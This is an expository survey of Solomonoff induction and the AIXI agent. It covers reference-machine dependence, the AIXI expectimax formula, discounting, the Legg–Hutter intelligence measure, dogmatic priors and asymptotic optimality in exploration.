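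This strengthens his argument that M owes its reliability to dominance, since the link to short programs comes from just one way of writing the priors. Wood and colleagues support it further by showing that even the mixture form is unnecessary. Every mixture leaves some probability that the sequence stops after any given point. If we change only the first step of a universal prior, so that 0 and 1 each get probability 1/2 and there is no probability of stopping there, the result is no longer a universal mixture. It still dominates every hypothesis, which is all the convergence proof requires.

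A defender of Ockham's razor can correctly reply that some preference among hypotheses is unavoidable. If the weights add up to at most 1, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses can have weights above 1/1,000, so nearly all of an infinite list must get very little weight. But this does not determine which hypotheses get the most. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code in which likely strings have short descriptions, so every predictor prefers what is simple in some language. Sterkenburg is right that M's convergence does not justify preferring the hypotheses that people find simple. Justifying that preference would require a separate argument for a particular language.

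### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of M usually answer the problem of machine choice by noting that, if a computable source generates the data, the predictions of all universal priors converge in the long run to the true probabilities, and so to each other. They answer the problem of M's uncomputability by pointing to approximations, such as running every program for a limited time. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that these two answers do not work together, as Sterkenburg reports.

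The argument that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run relies on M's ability to learn every computable sequence. Hilary Putnam showed that no computable predictor has this ability, so every computable approximation of M fails on some computable sequences. Two approximations can fail on different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will ever agree. Nobody can use M itself because it is incomputable, and M's convergence doesn't justify dismissing the choice of machine for the approximations people can use.

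The choice of reference machine matters even more for time-limited approximations of Solomonoff induction, as Sterkenburg's objection to them shows. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine that emulates only that method within the time limit. "Always give 1 a probability of 0.9" and "always give 0 a probability of 0.9" therefore both count as approximations, though their predictions never converge. Raising the time limit as more data arrive does not avoid the problem if a program decides when to raise it, because the whole procedure is still a computable predictor.

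Allowing only approximations that are certain to agree in the long run would leave some computable patterns that none of them could learn. M was meant to avoid ruling out such patterns in advance.

The dilemma is sound, although how much it matters in practice depends on what the approximations include. Dominance also works for smaller mixtures. If two approximations both give positive weight to the program that generates the data, both converge to its probabilities, whatever they do on other data. Ebtekar and colleagues describe one approximation that competes with every short, fast predictor, but its running time grows exponentially with the predictor's length. Two people using such methods can expect to agree on patterns that both methods cover, but they cannot claim to have a universal prior, and they have to defend what they included.

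### Solomonoff induction from an information vantage point

In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues responded to the problem of machine choice by giving up on absolute simplicity and instead preferring programs that are easy to reach from what the observer already has. A program that prints *Hamlet* must contain the play in some form if the observer has no other resources, but an observer with a copy needs only a few words to point to it. An observer's information vantage point is everything they have access to in this way.

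The reference machine can be given a second input, an endless string q that holds the observer's information, such as a snapshot of the web. M^q(x) is the probability that the machine, given a random program and access to q, prints output that begins with x. A program that reads Python and a public data set from q and adapts them to a new task is short, because only its own instructions count toward its length.

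Their theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor. Let p be the rival's code. The information that p adds about the data x is the number of bits by which the loss on x falls when the machine can consult p as well as q:

I(p : x | q) = log₂( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ).

For all data x,

loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x | q) + constant,

where the constant depends only on the reference machine. If a forecaster beats M^q by 300 bits on next year's election results, its code must contain roughly 300 bits of information about those results that q lacks.

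In the proof, a machine that can consult p runs the rival's code using a fixed instruction, so M^p(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives x. The regret is therefore at most log₂(M^p(x)/M^q(x)) plus a constant. Multiplying and dividing by M^(p,q)(x) turns this logarithm into the information that p adds to q minus the information that q adds to p. A program can ignore information it does not need, so extra access lowers the log-probability of x by at most a constant. The subtracted term is therefore no lower than a negative constant, and dropping it gives the theorem.

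A second theorem limits anyone's ability to obtain a better rival. Suppose an r-bit procedure produces p from q, possibly using coin flips. Then p contains, on average, at most r bits of new information about x, plus a constant. The probability of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is below one in a million. Ebtekar and colleagues assume that human invention is a computable process that works on what people already know. If so, nobody can expect to design a predictor that beats M^q by much.

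This makes the dispute over machines much less important. When q contains a 1,000-bit interpreter, a program can give the interpreter's address instead of including a copy, and about 30 bits can distinguish a billion addresses. This also gives short programs a purpose that Sterkenburg found missing. Any positive weights give dominance, but regret stays small against the methods people could have used instead only if those methods have large weights, as short programs do.

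The method of Ebtekar and colleagues still depends on the choice of reference machine. They acknowledge that any finite amount of information in q can be built into the machine, which makes their method ordinary Solomonoff induction on a different machine. They give a reason for choosing that machine, but a version of V that can also consult q could still make the same 100 mistakes. They propose that people agree on a machine that keeps the constants small, which is a sensible convention but does not follow from the theorem.

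One must also choose which information goes in q and which goes in the sequence. Suppose the data so far are a long run of zeros. If the zeros are the start of the sequence, the probability that a 1 comes next approaches zero as the run grows. If they are stored in q and prediction starts afresh, that probability stays above a fixed positive level however long the run was, because programs are judged only on the new data and "begin with a 1" is a short program. Starting afresh gives a separate guarantee for each new batch of data, while treating all the data as one sequence gives a better guarantee for the total.

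The theorem also covers only log loss. Suppose a sequence is constructed by always choosing the bit that M^q considers less likely. A person who always guesses the likelier bit is then wrong every time, while at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time, even though neither rule contains significant information about the sequence. Such data are unlikely to arise naturally, because the construction uses M^q, which is uncomputable.

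Ebtekar and colleagues are closer to Sterkenburg on Ockham's razor than their disagreement suggests. They claim only that no method we could run would predict much better than M^q, not that the world is simple or that M^q will predict it well. M^q itself cannot be run, because it is uncomputable. They treat it as an upper limit on what real methods can achieve. Neth's dilemma does not threaten that use, but it applies again when someone predicts with a computable substitute.

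## AIXI: how the agent chooses an action

In each cycle k, AIXI sends the environment an action aₖ and receives a percept, which consists of an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ. In chess, for example, the action might be a move, the observation the opponent's reply, and the reward 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines. Each machine reads what the other writes and has a private work tape. The percept in cycle k can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the action aₖ, but not on later actions.

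### The formula

For an agent with a lifetime of m cycles, Hutter writes the whole of AIXI in one line:

aₖ = argmax_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−length(q))

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, where U is the reference machine. "Argmax" means the action that achieves the maximum. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

Each program q is a complete, deterministic hypothesis about the environment. It takes a list of actions as input and prints a list of percepts. The agent has already received the first k − 1 percepts, so AIXI permanently eliminates any program that would have printed different ones in response to the agent's past actions. The remaining percepts describe one possible future, and q counts toward that future only if it would print those percepts in response to the actions being considered. AIXI learns by eliminating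 programs, so it needs no separate learning procedure.

Each surviving program q has weight 2^(−length(q)), as in Solomonoff's prior. A group of deterministic programs can represent a random environment, so chance needs no special treatment. For example, a short program might read n extra bits and print them as the results of n coin flips. There are 2ⁿ versions of this program, one for each sequence of results, and all have the same length and therefore the same weight. Together they give every sequence the same probability, as a fair coin does.

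The term (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward from now on in one possible future. The sum over oₘrₘ averages over the percepts that could follow the last action, and max_aₘ picks the last action with the highest average. The same two operations then apply to the previous cycle, and so on back to the present. This alternation of averaging and maximizing is the expectimax algorithm. It lets the agent give up reward now for more reward later. An agent that maximized only its next reward would play chess badly, because the reward for winning comes at the end.

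A true average would divide by the total weight of all programs that fit the history. That total is the same for every action, so leaving it out does not change which action is best. If two actions tie, *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) allows the agent to take either.

### A choice with two steps left

Suppose only two environments fit the history, A with weight 1/4 and B with weight 1/8, so the agent gives A a probability of 2/3. The agent can take a safe action, which always yields a reward of 0.7, or a risky action, which always yields 1 in A and 0 in B.

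With one step left, the risky action has an expected reward of 2/3, or about 0.667, so the agent plays safe. With two steps left, it has more plans to compare:

| Plan | Total in A | Total in B | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe twice | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Risky twice | 2 | 0 | 1.333 |
| One of each, in a fixed order | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.367 |
| Risky first, then risky again if it paid and safe if it did not | 2 | 0.7 | 1.567 |

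The last plan is the best, so the agent tries the risky action first. It gives up about 0.033 in expected reward on the first step, but it learns which environment it is in. This raises the expected reward on the second step from 0.7 to 0.9.

The example also shows why the maxima and sums in the formula have to alternate in time order. Under the best plan, the agent chooses its second action after seeing the first reward. If the agent had to fix both actions before averaging over percepts, it would compare only the first three plans and choose to play safe twice.

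AIXI therefore needs no extra reward for curiosity, since an agent that plans over a mixture already values information that can improve its later actions. How much it values information depends on the prior and the time left. With n steps left, the risky action is worth trying if the probability of A is above 0.7/(0.3n + 0.7). This threshold is 0.7 with one step left, about 0.54 with two and about 0.02 with a hundred. An agent that gave A a probability of 1 percent would take the safe action for all hundred steps. It would never learn which environment it was in, because the safe action gives the same reward in both.

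### The best policy in a mixture

AIXI also has a shorter definition that does not mention individual programs. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, combine many environments ν into one mixture:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Here eᵢ is the percept in cycle i and w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which are only inputs. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ when the mixture includes every lower semicomputable environment.

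If the weights add up to 1, ξ behaves as if one environment ν were chosen at random at the start, with probability w(ν), and kept forever, without the agent knowing which one it was. AIXI is the agent with the highest expected reward under this random choice.

Hutter derived AIXI from AIμ, an agent that knows the environment's true probabilities μ, by replacing μ with ξ. He also proved that comparing complete policies by their average total reward over all programs gives the same actions for AIXI as working backward one action at a time with expectimax. The two methods agree because a policy specifies an action for every possible history, so choosing the best action at each history gives the best policy.

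### Why actions do not count as evidence

In the two-step example, choosing the risky action leaves the probability of A at 2/3, and only the reward that follows changes it. In general, AIXI updates the weights of its hypotheses using the probabilities they assign to percepts, and they assign none to AIXI's own actions. In causal terms, those actions are interventions, meaning that the agent sets them from outside the model.

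*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Someone who sees the expert open box 1 can correctly conclude that the prize is there.

Suppose an agent learns a probability model from recordings of the expert and uses it to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. The model gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the agent picks one at random, say box 1. If it then treats its own choice as evidence, as it would the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. If it instead treats its choice as an intervention, the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at 1/2, which is correct because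 the random choice doesn't depend on where the prize is.

AIXI avoids this mistake because its environments take actions as inputs. Hutter left open the alternative of treating actions as random variables too, with their own universal distribution, and conditioning on them afterward. The box example is a strong reason to avoid this alternative unless the agent has a separate rule for its own actions.

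In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) uses hypotheses that generate whole interactions, including the actions, so that an agent can learn behavior from demonstrations. When the agent itself acts, Ortega's rule keeps the weights of the hypotheses unchanged until the world responds.

Interventions are harder to handle when the agent's choice is correlated with something it does not cause. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the example of a parasite that makes people more likely to pet cats. Refusing to pet a kitten would be evidence of being healthy, but it would not make anyone healthier, so an agent that refused for that reason would give up a pleasure for nothing.

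The second case is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that contains a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box, but only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. An agent that treats its choice as evidence of what was predicted takes one box and usually gets the million, while an agent that treats its choice as an intervention on boxes whose contents are already fixed takes both and usually gets only the thousand. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither rule gives the best result in every case.

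AIXI's definition does not determine what it would do in Newcomb's problem. Some programs fix the contents of the box in advance, while others output a million-dollar reward whenever the agent takes one box. Both kinds can fit the same history, so AIXI's choice depends on how much weight it gives each kind.

### Finite lifetimes and discounting

With a lifetime of m cycles, AIXI counts all rewards up to cycle m equally and ignores any later ones. The final cycle has to stay fixed. Suppose an agent can collect a prize once, and the prize grows slightly each day. An agent with a fixed last day waits until then and collects it, but an agent that always considers only today and tomorrow plans each day to collect it tomorrow and never does. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of planning time-inconsistent, because the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

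The discounted version has no final cycle, and its reward weights γᵢ must have a finite sum. Leike and Hutter cover both versions with one definition, since a fixed lifetime of m cycles is the case where the weights are 1 up to cycle m and 0 afterward. An optimal policy exists if rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions and percepts.

Under the geometric discount γᵢ = αⁱ with α = 0.99, rewards 459 or more cycles away can together contribute at most 1 percent of the highest possible value. A discount therefore sets a time scale even when there is no final cycle.

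Letting m grow without limit does not remove the need to choose a time scale. In an example from Hutter, s days of work in a row earn s² days of holiday, and only holidays give reward. An agent with 110 days works for 10 and then rests for 100. An agent with more time works longer before resting. Without a last day, even an agent that knows the environment perfectly can always gain by postponing its holiday, so it works forever and gets no reward.

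The time horizon and the reference machine are both significant arbitrary choices in AIXI, although Hutter regarded only the time horizon as one. The reference machine sets the weights on environments, so it can change which actions look worth trying.

### What AIXI assumes and what it leaves out

AIXI's definition and the standard results about it rely on several assumptions:

- The environment is computable, although it may involve chance. The mixture then includes the true environment. This assumption is much weaker than those behind most learning methods, but it could still be false.
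- Computing time is unlimited. Even then, no program can calculate AIXI's actions exactly. Hutter points out that unlimited computing would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has defined the driving problem precisely. He offers AIXI as a precise definition of the general problem.
- There are finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards have fixed limits. This ensures that expected rewards and a best action exist.
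- Rewards come from outside the agent as part of its percepts. Hutter expected people to supply them. AIXI maximizes these numbers whether or not they reflect what people wanted.
- The agent is not part of the environment. The environment affects it only through percepts and knows nothing about it except its actions. Everitt and colleagues note that this suits a program playing chess, but not an agent that runs on hardware inside the world it acts on.

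Ordinary reinforcement learning often makes stronger assumptions about the environment. Many methods assume that the agent can observe a Markov state, which summarizes the present so that earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next. A chess position is nearly a Markov state, but a robot's camera image often is not, because two corridors may look identical and the robot may have to remember its earlier turns to know which one it is in. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, needs the Markov assumption to guarantee convergence.

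AIXI uses its entire history as the state. A complete history never repeats, so AIXI cannot learn by averaging the results of earlier visits to the same state. It has to generalize through programs that explain its past and predict its future, which makes it a model-based agent. Kim and Lee point out that most practical reinforcement learning instead learns values or policies directly from experience.

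AIXI generally acts in one continuous run without resets, and nothing guarantees that it can recover from a bad action. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, often divides experience into separate episodes, such as games of chess, so that a disastrous mistake affects only one game. Hutter treats independent episodes as a special case, in which planning beyond the current episode makes no difference for an agent that already knows the environment.

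## In what sense AIXI is optimal or most intelligent

AIXI is Bayes optimal by definition, because no other policy has a higher expected reward under its prior. This does not show that AIXI would do well in its actual environment, because the prior may be a poor guide to that environment. Hutter originally hoped that AIXI would also be universally optimal, meaning that no program could solve or learn problems in significantly fewer cycles of interaction. He said he expected this but did not present it as a theorem, and he looked for weaker properties that he could prove.

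### Pareto optimality and self-optimization

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that AIXI has this property. Suppose a rival did at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better somewhere. Every environment has a positive weight, so the rival's weighted average value would be higher than AIXI's. But AIXI has the highest weighted average by definition, so no such rival exists.

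Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a minimum requirement, since a Pareto-optimal policy might still miss large gains in many environments to avoid a small loss in one. He also proved that AIXI has a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality. Compared with AIXI, any other policy's total gains across environments, weighted by the prior, never exceed its total weighted losses. This limit is loose for complex environments because the prior gives them so little weight. A policy that does 0.0001 worse than AIXI in an environment with a 10-bit description could still do up to about 0.1 better in one with a 20-bit description.

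A policy is self-optimizing in a class of environments if, in each of them, its average reward per cycle approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimizing in a class, then so is the policy that maximizes expected reward in a mixture over that class.

The proof uses each policy's shortfall, which is the gap between its reward and the best possible reward. The mixture policy has the smallest weighted average shortfall, so its shortfall in a single environment μ is at most the other policy's average shortfall divided by μ's weight. Suppose the other policy's shortfall over a million cycles is at most 5 in every environment, and μ has a weight of 1/1,000. The mixture policy's shortfall in μ is then at most 5,000, or 0.005 per cycle.

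Ergodic Markov decision processes are one class of environments with self-optimizing policies. In these, the agent always observes a Markov state, and some policy visits every state infinitely often, so an agent can recover from its mistakes. Hutter's proof uses an agent that acts at random for about m^(2/3) of its m cycles to estimate how the environment works, then follows the best policy for its estimates. With a million cycles, it explores for about 10,000, or 1 percent. If the agent discounts rewards, it must also look further ahead as it ages. Weighting the reward in cycle k by 1/k² has this effect, but geometric discounting does not.

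### Heaven and hell

No policy is self-optimizing in the class of all computable environments. Hutter's example uses only two environments with two actions each. In both, the agent's first action determines all its rewards. In one environment, starting with action 1 leads to heaven, a reward of 1 in every cycle, and starting with action 0 leads to hell, a reward of 0 in every cycle. The other environment swaps the two outcomes.

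An agent that knows which environment it is in can collect the full reward. Without that knowledge, any fixed first action leads to hell in one of the two environments, and choosing by coin flip gives half the possible reward on average in each. Both environments have short programs, so AIXI's mixture includes them. Hell is an extreme example of a trap, which is a situation that permanently limits the reward an agent can get.

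Hutter thought it unfair to blame an agent heavily for one decision it lacked the information to make. He suggested counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward, so that going to hell counts as one mistake. He expected AIXI's share of wrong decisions to approach zero in every practically relevant environment.

Even without traps, no agent can have an error bound like Solomonoff's. Suppose one of about a million possible actions always gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Specifying the right action takes about 20 bits, and under Solomonoff's bound a predictor would make at most about 20 errors on a sequence that simple. But an agent looking for the right action may need about a million attempts, because each failure rules out only the action it tried. The number of errors can therefore grow like 2^(K(μ)), and Hutter points out that this is true of every agent that does not know μ in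 advance.

The self-optimization theorem does not apply to AIXI, even if the environment AIXI faces happens to be ergodic. The theorem concerns an agent whose mixture contains only environments from a suitable class, and Hutter notes that each class has its own such agent. AIXI's mixture contains every computable environment, including all the computable traps. Legg summarized the theorem as a proof that universal agents converge to optimal behavior wherever a general agent can do so, which is easy to misread as a result about AIXI.

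### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

The theory behind AIXI also provides a way to score other agents. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter describe intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a formula for the intelligence of a policy π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum covers all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. The limit on total reward removes the need to choose a discount, because each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time.

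Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents that use Ockham's razor score higher on average. The weight depends on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An environment with extremely complicated observations might always give the highest reward, so that even an agent that does nothing succeeds.

The measure favors generality over specialized skill. If the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to describe, perfect chess adds at most 2^(−1,000) to an agent's score, while an environment with a 20-bit description can add up to about a millionth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue therefore scores below a simple program that records which actions have led to reward after each observation. That program does badly in an environment that rewards alternating between two actions, because it does not remember its own last action. A program with a longer memory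 can learn to alternate and scores higher still.

AIXI has the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure by construction. The measure scores a policy by its weighted average value over all environments, which equals its value in the mixture ξ, and AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. The two match because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from a ranking of agents that Hutter had based on AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore evidence of its intelligence only if there are other reasons to accept the measure.

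### Estimating the measure by sampling programs

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by testing agents on randomly generated programs. Generating the programs by coin flips automatically gives short ones more weight. They used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as the reference machine and added an instruction that produces random symbols.

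Each program received the agent's actions and returned an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 steps in any cycle, and about 90 percent stayed within this limit. They ran each program twice, reversing the sign of every reward the second time, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

Legg and Veness tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the random agent did worst, and the next worst was an agent that ignored its observations and tracked only the average reward of each action. Three versions of Q-learning did better, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, did best. However, MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter runs. Changing the number of symbols on the tape or the order in which programs returned observations and rewards had little effect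 on the results.

This shows that the test can produce a sensible ranking, but all the variations were small changes to one machine. Legg and Veness called the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure, citing Bill Hibbard's 2009 work. They hoped that any fairly simple and natural machine would give sensible results, but acknowledged that they had only one data point.

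Another objection is to the preference for simple environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Ockham's razor. The criticism is fair because the informal definition mentions only a wide range of environments. An agent that does well in the environments people care about could score poorly if those environments are complex.

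The measure also depends only on behavior. Under a geometric discount of 0.99, an agent could store in a table AIXI's action for every possible history of the first 459 cycles, do nothing afterwards, and still score within 0.01 of AIXI. Nobody could build this table, but it would be finite, and looking up actions in it would involve no reasoning. Some people would not call that intelligence, although Legg and Hutter deliberately place no limits on how an agent works inside.

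### Every policy is Pareto optimal

In 2012, Hutter still thought AIXI was probably optimal in stronger senses than those he had proved. He also noted that some notions of optimality were weaker than desired and others too strong for any agent to satisfy. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that Pareto optimality is so weak that every policy satisfies it in the class of all computable environments.

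Suppose some rival policy does at least as well as the policy of doing nothing in every environment, and better in at least one. There must be some history after which the rival acts and the idle policy does not. We can construct an environment that produces exactly this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does nothing and 0 forever otherwise. The idle policy does better than the rival in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

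For any policy and any rival, the same construction gives an environment in which the policy earns more reward than the rival. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because they reward one policy and punish the others. They are computable, since a program only needs to store one finite history and one action. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal, including that of an agent that does nothing, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from such an agent.

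Balanced Pareto optimality does distinguish between policies, but it is equivalent to having the highest Legg–Hutter score. Both mean having the highest average value under the prior's weights, so both depend on the reference machine. How much this matters depends on how far changing the machine can alter AIXI's behavior.

### Indifferent and dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter first construct a prior that makes AIXI indifferent between all policies. For an agent that lives for m cycles and has two actions, 0 and 1, they modify the reference machine so that it reads m extra random bits at the start of each program. In each cycle, one of these bits determines whether the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program.

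The agent now assigns any given outcome the same probability whichever action it takes. Experience does not help, because each cycle uses a new random bit. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, and what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the result no longer holds if the agent lives longer than m cycles.

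The dogmatic prior is a more serious problem, because it works without a fixed lifetime and can make AIXI strictly prefer almost any behavior. Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy π and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever once the agent deviates. They then combine the two:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

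where ε is a small positive number. This is also a universal mixture, because it still gives every environment a positive weight. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees. The probability of ν therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε), however long the agent lives.

With ε = 1/19, this probability is 0.95. Suppose that π is the policy of staying put, which gives a reward of 0.1 in every cycle. The agent assigns probability 0.95 to receiving zero reward forever if it moves. Even if moving would otherwise give the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle, its expected reward is at most 0.05 per cycle. Staying put gives at least twice as much, so the agent stays. It learns nothing new about moving by staying put, so it makes the same choice in the next cycle.

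If moving would give a reward of 1 per cycle, the agent loses 0.9 in every cycle and never finds out. Counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward gives no better result, because the agent makes a wrong decision every time. In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, a longer life made exploring more attractive because the agent could go back to the safe action after a bad result. A longer life does not have that effect here, because the agent expects the punishment to last for the rest of its life.

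Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a policy π follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε per cycle on average. For example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior will get only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem, because it has almost nothing to lose by deviating from π when it expects π's next guess to be wrong.

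A bad prior does much less harm in prediction. Suppose an observer with the same beliefs watches another agent move and receive a reward of 1. The observer's probability of eternal punishment immediately falls from 0.95 to 0. Compared with using ξ alone, the bad prior adds at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, to the observer's total future log loss. An agent's beliefs, unlike an observer's, affect which data it gets. AIXI does learn to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but the dogmatic agent already predicts correctly what happens when it stays put, and is wrong about what would happen if it moved, which it never does.

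Neither AIXI's behavior nor its intelligence score has a counterpart to the invariance theorem. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure based on another, because a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that does badly on that measure. Changing the measure while keeping AIXI fixed can also lower its score. Suppose the measure gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine for which the policy scores almost as high as possible on the resulting measure.

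### Defending AIXI's optimality

Hutter had already suggested defending AIXI as optimal by construction. He compared this to choosing between slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The standard Bayesian solution treats all payout probabilities as equally likely at first and maximizes expected total winnings. Many people call this solution optimal, even though a different prior would lead to different choices.

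*Universal Intelligence* supports this view with a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins a note by answering "Yes" and gets nothing for "No". The player doesn't know that the questioner will shoot anyone who answers "Yes" in the thirteenth round. Legg and Hutter argue that "Yes" is still the most intelligent answer in that round, given what the player knows. By this standard, the dogmatic agent also chooses well, since staying put is the best action given its beliefs.

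The defense is sound, and none of Leike and Hutter's results contradict it. But it applies to every Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward, whatever its prior. Hutter originally claimed that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent, and an agent that starts 95 percent sure of eternal punishment is clearly biased. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine. Supporting Hutter's stronger claim would require showing that AIXI's prior is reasonable.

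Researchers usually justify the universal prior by a preference for simplicity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025), which extends AIXI to agents that are part of their world, still gives simple worlds more weight. But a preference for simplicity does not rule out dogmatic priors. A world where an agent that moves never receives reward again is easy to describe, so every universal prior gives it some weight, and the choice of universal machine determines how much.

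One could require the chosen machine and some standard machine to have short interpreters for each other. This would exclude the indifferent machine, which needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs, but not the dogmatic machine, which needs only about five when ε = 1/19. In the other direction, the interpreter mainly has to describe the standard machine, π and ε, which can all be simple. Leike and Hutter point out that such a rule still requires someone to choose the standard machine.

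Another proposal, which Legg and Veness attribute to *Universal Intelligence*, is to let agents practice on sample environments before the test. They expected AIXI to score highly on any machine after such training. A dogmatic agent that chose its own actions would stay put during training too, so it would not learn that moving is safe. A teacher could help by making it move, but a universal prior also includes environments in which moving is punished only after the teacher leaves.

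Restricting the class of environments works better. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally if its mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes and it plans further ahead over time. No prior over this class can make the agent dogmatic forever, because the class contains no eternal punishments. But such an agent is no longer universal, and it could not represent a permanent mistake, such as driving off a cliff. The alternative is to keep all computable environments and make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior, which means sometimes taking actions it believes are probably disastrous.

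## Exploration and agents that learn to act optimally

A dogmatic prior is an extreme case, but AIXI can stop exploring too soon under any universal prior. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would eventually do as well, on average over time, as an agent that knew its environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), his proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter also credit a 2013 paper by Orseau with this result.

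*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how this happens with a small example. Suppose an agent has two buttons. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5. Button B gives 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to B always giving 0, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to B switching to 1 at step i, counting from 0. It discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, and values are normalized so that a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5.

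At step 0, B gives a reward with probability 1/4. Trying it once, and returning to A if it fails, has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries B at step 100 and gets no reward. The probability that B will never give a reward is now 102/103, and another try has a value of at most about 0.455. The agent therefore presses A, which reveals nothing about B, so its beliefs never change and it keeps pressing A forever. If B starts giving rewards at step 101, the agent loses half the available reward for the rest of its life, although every choice was optimal under its prior.

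### Three kinds of asymptotic optimality

An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value approaches the best achievable value from its current history, in every environment of a given class. Call the difference between these two values the gap. The definition has three main versions:

- Strong: the gap goes to zero with probability 1.
- Weak: the average of the gap over the agent's life so far goes to zero with probability 1.
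- In mean: the expected gap goes to zero.

Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other, as Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) explain in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. An agent that presses the wrong one of two buttons at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 mistakes in its first million steps, so it is weakly optimal. It is not strongly optimal, because the gap rises again at every mistake.

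All three versions measure the gap from the agent's current situation. An agent that has entered hell therefore counts as optimal from then on, since no policy could do better there.

### Why strong optimality requires randomness

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments, under any computable discount. Their proof starts with an environment where the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. With a discount of 0.99, the next 29 steps carry about a quarter of the total weight of future rewards. After some step T, a strongly optimal agent must therefore never choose down 29 times in a row, because otherwise the gap between its value and the optimal value would not shrink to zero.

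A second environment is identical to the first up to step T. After that, choosing down 29 times in a row unlocks a reward of 1 for each later choice of down. The agent behaves exactly as it did in the first environment, so it never finds this reward. It gets at most 1/2, while switching to down permanently would be worth about 3/4.

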